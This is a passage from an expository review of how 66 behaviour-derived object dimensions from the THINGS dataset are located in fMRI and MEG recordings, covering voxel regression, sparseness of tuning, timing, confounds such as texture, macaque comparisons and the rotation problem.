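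E and colleagues tried something similar with the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, prompting it to reason about the decisive human dimension. Agreement with people fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. But the model often listed irrelevant properties until it ran out of space and never gave an answer, so the drop doesn't show whether reasoning about the right dimension would have led it to the human choice.

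## Locating the dimensions in the brain

People's choices can't show where or when the brain processes the properties behind the dimensions, so researchers have looked for the dimensions in two kinds of brain recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. It can separate points about two millimetres apart but is too slow to follow the processing of a single picture. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. It follows changes within thousandths of a second but locates their sources only roughly. Hebart and colleagues released both kinds of recording, made while people looked at THINGS photographs, together with the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices.

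### Predicting a voxel's response from the weights

Contier, Baker and Hebart used the fMRI recordings in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*. Three people each saw 8,740 photographs of 720 objects over 12 sessions, with each photograph on screen for half a second. The researchers then took four steps:

1. Give every photograph a weight on each of the 66 human dimensions.
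2. For each voxel, use ordinary regression to find the coefficients that best predict its responses from these weights.
3. Leave out one session at a time, fit the coefficients to the other 11, and predict the responses in the session left out. Apart from 100 photographs that recurred in every session, the test images are new to the model.
4. Divide the variance explained by the voxel's noise ceiling.

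The formula in the second step is the same for every voxel, but the coefficients differ:

predicted response = constant + Σ (coefficient × weight)

People had judged only one photograph of each object. For the other photographs, the researchers estimated the weights from CLIP's responses using ridge regression, as DimPred does. For all 66 dimensions, these estimates predicted brain activity better than a single weight per object did.

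A voxel's noise ceiling depends on how consistently it responds when the same photographs are repeated. If the ceiling is 20% and the model explains 8% of the variance, dividing by the ceiling gives a corrected figure of 40%. This correction makes voxels comparable, but it scales up small numbers where the ceiling is low. Contier and colleagues acknowledge that only a much larger data set could show whether the results would hold with much higher ceilings.

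### From early visual cortex to the frontal lobe

The predictions were most accurate in high-level visual areas at the side and underside of the brain. They were also better than chance in early visual cortex, which receives visual information first, and in parts of the frontal lobe. The pattern covered largely the same areas in all three people and in BOLD5000, an independent fMRI dataset.

This is a wider spread than Hebart and colleagues found in 2023, when they compared tables of similarities using RSA. The difference is probably because regression, unlike RSA, can weight each dimension separately for every voxel, as in the brain comparisons of ChatGPT and Gemini. A minor dimension like "grid or grating" can have a large coefficient in one area and a small one elsewhere. Early visual cortex can therefore contain information about some dimensions even if its overall similarities don't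 resemble people's judgments.

The coefficients also produce a map of the brain for each dimension. Many of these maps match what earlier research found with hand-picked images.

| Dimension | Where it predicts stronger responses | Known role of the area |
|---|---|---|
| Head; body part | Fusiform and occipital face areas; extrastriate body area | Faces; bodies |
| House or furnishing; transportation; outdoors | Parahippocampal, medial and occipital place areas | Scenes |
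| Food | Next to the fusiform gyrus | Food |
| Tools | Middle temporal gyrus | Tools |
| Grid or grating; repetitive or spiky | Early visual cortex | Edges and fine patterns |

Other maps were new, including one that Contier and colleagues describe for a dimension of bugs and other small non-mammals, probably the one listed earlier as "disgusting or slimy". Unlike the "animal" dimension, it was not associated with responses in face and body areas, perhaps because a beetle's face and limbs look little like a mammal's.

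A few maps differed between participants, including those for "feminine (stereotypical)", "hobby-related" and "foot or walking". The researchers take this as a sign that their procedure does not automatically produce a consistent map for every dimension.

### Category-selective areas as sparsely tuned areas

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how to describe high-level visual cortex. Some emphasise areas that specialise in a category, such as faces, while others emphasise properties that vary gradually across a wide stretch of cortex, such as animacy or size. Contier and colleagues propose that a specialised area is simply one that responds to very few dimensions.

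To test this, they measured how unevenly each voxel's coefficients spread over the n = 66 dimensions:

sparseness = [√n − (sum of coefficients) / √(sum of squared coefficients)] / (√n − 1)

A voxel with one non-zero coefficient gets a value of 1, and a voxel with 66 equal coefficients gets 0. A voxel with four equal coefficients and 62 zeros gets 0.86, and one with 33 equal coefficients and 33 zeros gets 0.33.

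The researchers set negative coefficients to zero before calculating sparseness, which makes every voxel look sparser. If a voxel's coefficients were random numbers spread evenly around zero, about half would be set to zero and its sparseness would be around 0.5. The raw values mean little by themselves, so the researchers compared them with the values of voxels that the model could not predict at all.

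Areas selective for faces and bodies had the sparsest tuning in all three participants, meaning they responded to the fewest dimensions. Sparseness was less consistent in scene areas, and early visual cortex responded to a broad mixture of dimensions. One face-selective area, in the superior temporal sulcus, was very sparsely tuned in two participants. The third participant lacked this area and showed no increase in sparseness at that location. The face and body areas differed mostly in their response to a single dimension, "head", and responded very similarly to the others.

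The researchers also used sparseness to identify two other regions, one in front of the fusiform face area and one in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. The THINGS photographs that best matched each region's coefficients showed animal faces for the first and sweet food for the second. These findings are more tentative because the researchers picked the regions by eye from maps that they had not corrected for testing many voxels, and they describe the search as exploratory.

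### Dimensions against categories

If the brain mainly sorts objects into categories, a list of categories should predict its responses at least as well as the dimensions do. Contier and colleagues compared a category model with a dimension model. The category model recorded whether each photograph showed something from 50 categories, such as birds, clothing or vehicles, with two more categories for human faces and body parts. For each of the original 50, they chose the one dimension that best identified its members. Some dimensions were chosen for several categories ("animal" could cover both birds and insects), so the dimension model had 30 dimensions, compared with 52 categories. They kept the dimension model smaller to favour the categories.

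They then split the variance into the part both models explained and the part only one explained. To find what the dimensions added, they removed from both the dimensions and the brain responses everything the categories could predict, then tested whether the remainders still matched. The table gives the median across voxels, corrected for the noise ceiling.

| Variance explained by | High-level visual areas | Early visual areas |
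|---|---|---|
| Both models | 19% | 4% |
| Dimensions only | 10% | 8% |
| Categories only | 2% | About 1% (across the visual system) |

The dimensions did better than the other model everywhere, and in the best voxels they explained an additional 35% of the variance. In high-level areas, though, the two models mostly explained the same variance. For example, either model can describe a voxel that responds to animals.

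The comparison was also less favourable to the categories than the count of 30 against 52 suggests. A category label is either present or absent, so a bowl of raspberries and a slice of white bread both count as food. The dimension weights come from CLIP for each photograph and can differ between two pictures of the same loaf. Part of the dimensions' advantage may therefore come from using graded values, or from visual detail that CLIP supplies, rather than from the choice of properties. A fairer comparison would use CLIP to estimate how strongly each photograph belongs to each category. We would expect such detail to contribute most to the advantage in early visual cortex, because the categories don't describe patterns or colour.

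### When each dimension appears

In *Dynamic Representation of Multidimensional Object Properties in the Human Brain*, Teichmann, Hebart and Baker (2026) analysed MEG recordings from four people. Each person saw 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each of the 1,854 objects. Each photograph appeared once, for half a second. The participants had to spot occasional computer-generated objects that do not exist, so they had no reason to think about how similar the objects were.

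The researchers reversed the direction of prediction used in the fMRI study. At each moment after a photograph appeared, they used the signals from 271 sensors to predict the photograph's weight on each dimension. They trained the regression on 11 sessions and tested it on the twelfth, which contained a new photograph of every object. The correlation between predicted and actual weights measures how much information about a dimension the signal contains at that moment.

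This information emerged about 80 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. By 100 milliseconds, 56 of the 66 dimensions were detectable in at least three of the four people, and by 150 milliseconds 65 were. The average over all dimensions peaked early, at about 100 milliseconds, and was highest at about 300 milliseconds.

Teichmann and colleagues then set aside the three noisiest dimensions and grouped the rest by the shape of their curves. The number of groups depends on an arbitrary cut-off, but two broad types emerged.

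| | Early type | Late type |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point | About 125 milliseconds | About 300 milliseconds |
| When the photograph disappears | Often a second peak | Usually no clear peak |
| Sensors with most information | Back of the head | Spread widely |
| Examples | Red; green; white; thin or flat; plant | Food; body or people; transportation; farm |

Most dimensions belonged to the late type. The early ones were largely visual and the late ones largely semantic, but "plant" and "bathroom" had early curves like those of the colours. Plants are usually green and bathroom fittings usually white, so the early signal for these two dimensions may come from colour alone.

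*Multidimensional dynamics of object representations in the human visual system*, another analysis of EEG and MEG recordings, found that the number of dimensions in the brain's response peaks within 100 milliseconds and then falls over several hundred milliseconds. The early response therefore seems to contain a lot of varied information about the picture, which makes it easier for a regression to find a correlate of almost any property in it.

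### How far participants agree

To test whether brain responses follow the same course over time in different people, Teichmann and colleagues trained the regression on one person's data and tested it on another's. The early peaks were almost unchanged. At about 200 milliseconds, the predictions became much worse than when the regression was trained and tested on the same person, and they recovered only partly afterwards. Colour dimensions, however, transferred well throughout.

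The researchers suggest that early signals reflect the picture and later ones reflect the person viewing it, perhaps because people differ in experience or knowledge. They argue that the later signal is not just noisier, because the gap between the two tests narrowed again after 200 milliseconds.

Differences in anatomy are another possible explanation. A regression trained on one person works on another only if the same information produces a similar pattern across both people's sensors. The later signals involve more of the brain, and people's brains fold differently, so two people could represent "food" in the same way and still produce different patterns. Testing whether people with similar late signals also make similar odd-one-out choices would help distinguish these explanations, but the 66 dimensions came from online workers, not the people whose brains were recorded.

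Each participant provided thousands of trials, so the results for each person are fairly secure, but it is much less certain how common they are in the population. An effect seen in three out of three people could still be absent in most of the population, because an effect present in only 37% of people would appear in all three about 5% of the time. For four out of four people, the corresponding figure is 47%. Agreement with BOLD5000 makes such low prevalence less likely for the fMRI maps.

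### Humans and macaques

Researchers can record from cells in the inferior temporal cortex far more precisely in macaques than in people. How well the results apply to people depends on how similarly the two species represent objects. *Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey* (2008) compared the two species' responses to the same photographs, using tables of the dissimilarities between response patterns. In both species the responses clustered by category, and the clusters matched. Like any use of representational similarity analysis (RSA), this comparison doesn't show which properties produced the match.

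In 2020, Bao and colleagues proposed two main axes for the macaque region, animacy and aspect ratio (how elongated an object is). *Temporal dynamics provide new insights into the dimensions underlying object space* (Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers, 2024) describes a later fMRI test in people by Yargholi and Op de Beeck, which used images in which category, animacy and aspect ratio varied independently and found no response to aspect ratio. The two species may differ, or aspect ratio may have seemed important in macaques because it was correlated with other properties in the images. Repeating the macaque recordings with the images from the human study would help to decide between these explanations.

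When dimensions are extracted from each species' own responses, researchers don't have to choose the axes beforehand. They have used SRF to do this for macaque recordings and for one person's brain scans, but the two sets of dimensions are not directly comparable because the macaques saw THINGS objects and the person saw everyday scenes. Electrodes also record far fewer cells than a voxel contains. Mahner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by van Bree and Hebart among the studies that use non-negative dimensions to compare people, macaques and networks. If both species see the same images, extracting dimensions from each can distinguish those they share from those found in only one species, which the 2008 comparison could not do.

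### When a "food" dimension predicts early visual cortex

In *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Perceptual and Neural Responses to Natural Objects*, Watson and Andrews (2025) found "food" and "plant" among the dimensions most closely tied to early visual cortex. Cells there respond to edges, colours and fine patterns in small parts of an image, so they are unlikely to identify food.

Watson and Andrews used the same fMRI recordings, averaged over participants and over the 12 photographs of each object, and looked for a few combinations of the 66 dimensions that best predict the responses. The first combination ranged from people and body parts, with stronger responses in high-level areas, to food and plants, with stronger responses in early visual cortex. They suggest that texture is the likely reason. Photographs of berries, grains and leaves contain a lot of fine detail, which activates early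 visual cortex whatever the objects are.

To detect this problem, we would need photographs in which food content and fine detail vary independently. A test on held-out photographs can't reveal it, because the new photographs of food are just as detailed as the old ones. Agreement between participants doesn't reveal it either, since everyone's early visual cortex responds to fine detail.

| Photograph | If the area responds to food | If the area responds to texture |
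|---|---|---|
| Raspberries | Strong | Strong |
| Plain yoghurt | Strong | Weak |
| Gravel | Weak | Strong |
| White teapot | Weak | Weak |

Most photographs of food resemble the raspberries, so a regression on ordinary images will give "food" a positive coefficient in both cases.

Contier and colleagues instead argue that colour and texture help people recognise food and act on it, so a response to these features in early visual cortex is relevant to behaviour and not merely a confound. They suggest that this region might even favour certain features because they are useful in this way. They add that comparing their dimensions with a standard model of edges and patterns, or with a neural network, would neither support nor refute this idea.

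That is a reasonable position on what vision is for, but it doesn't establish what a label on a brain map means. Voxels that respond to visual detail because it helps people find food would also respond to gravel. Finding out whether an area represents food therefore requires a comparison with a model of image features. Contier and colleagues included an exploratory comparison with object shape, but their main comparison was with categories, which leave out colour and texture.

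The signal for "food" rises slowly to a peak at about 300 milliseconds, whereas a signal based only on colour and simple texture should peak early and sharply, like those of the colour dimensions. This is indirect evidence that the brain also processes something more complex about food, though that could still be a complicated visual feature, such as the typical look of a plated meal. The curve for "plant" comes early, so its timing doesn't provide similar evidence.

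CLIP may also account for some of the predictions' accuracy, as in the brain comparisons by Du and colleagues. Teichmann and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without CLIP, using one weight per object. The correlations were lower, but the overall pattern was similar. The study's preprint, *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain* (2025), specifies that this was true of the more semantic dimensions. CLIP's contribution is thus a greater concern for colour and shape.

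### Why good predictions don't single out these 66 axes

Suppose a voxel's response is twice an object's weight on "animal". In the earlier embedding of the dog, the cow and the car, the dog has a weight of 2, so the voxel's response to it is 4. After the embedding is rotated by 45 degrees, the dog's weights are 1.41 and −1.41, and coefficients of 1.41 and −1.41 again give a response of 4. The responses to the cow and the car also stay the same, at 4 and 0.

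Ordinary regression makes identical predictions from any rotation of the 66 dimensions, including one whose axes nobody could name. Accurate predictions therefore show that brain responses depend on the information in the embedding as a whole, but they give no reason to prefer "animal" and "food" as dimensions to blends of the two.

Watson and Andrews fitted their blends to 480 objects and tested them on 240 others. Five blends explained up to 48% of the variance in a location's responses, compared with up to 59% for all 66 dimensions. Outside the visual areas, the five blends did better because they were less prone to fit noise. The blends combined animacy, size, shape and category in ways that matched no earlier theory, and each changed gradually across the cortex. Watson and Andrews conclude that visual cortex reflects the way properties occur together in natural objects. If so, the brain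 might have no separate place for most of the 66 properties.

Sparse tuning is better evidence for the original axes, because rotation changes it. An area that responds to "head" and little else would respond to many dimensions after a random rotation. Researchers could measure how sparsely face and body areas are tuned under thousands of random rotations. If the original dimensions gave sparser tuning than nearly all of the rotated ones, the axes that people can name would have a special relationship to these areas. Van Dyck and Dobs's earlier finding that a small set of mostly semantic dimensions explains category selectivity suggests such a relationship, but it is also based on data from three people.

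### Evidence that the brain uses the dimensions

Even a voxel that responds to food and not to texture might play no part in judging similarity. The MEG participants were looking for objects that don't exist, not judging similarity, so their recordings show that the brain registers these properties even when the task doesn't require it. For the same reason, the recordings can't show whether the signals affect similarity judgments.

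Researchers could link each person's choices to their brain activity by collecting enough odd-one-out choices from everyone in the scanner to fit a separate embedding to each of them. If someone rarely groups objects by colour, colour should also have less influence on the brain signals that predict their choices. Contier and colleagues name the lack of individual dimensions as a limitation of their study.

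Interventions would give stronger evidence. Damage to category-selective areas can selectively impair object recognition, so some of these areas matter for behaviour. To test a dimension in a similar way, researchers could temporarily disrupt an area with a large coefficient for "food" and then repeat the odd-one-out task. If the brain uses that area's food signal, people should pair the lobster with the tomato less often when the dog is the third object. Choices that depend on other dimensions, such as pairing two red objects that are not food, should stay the same. If all choices became equally erratic, the disruption would show only that the area helps people see.
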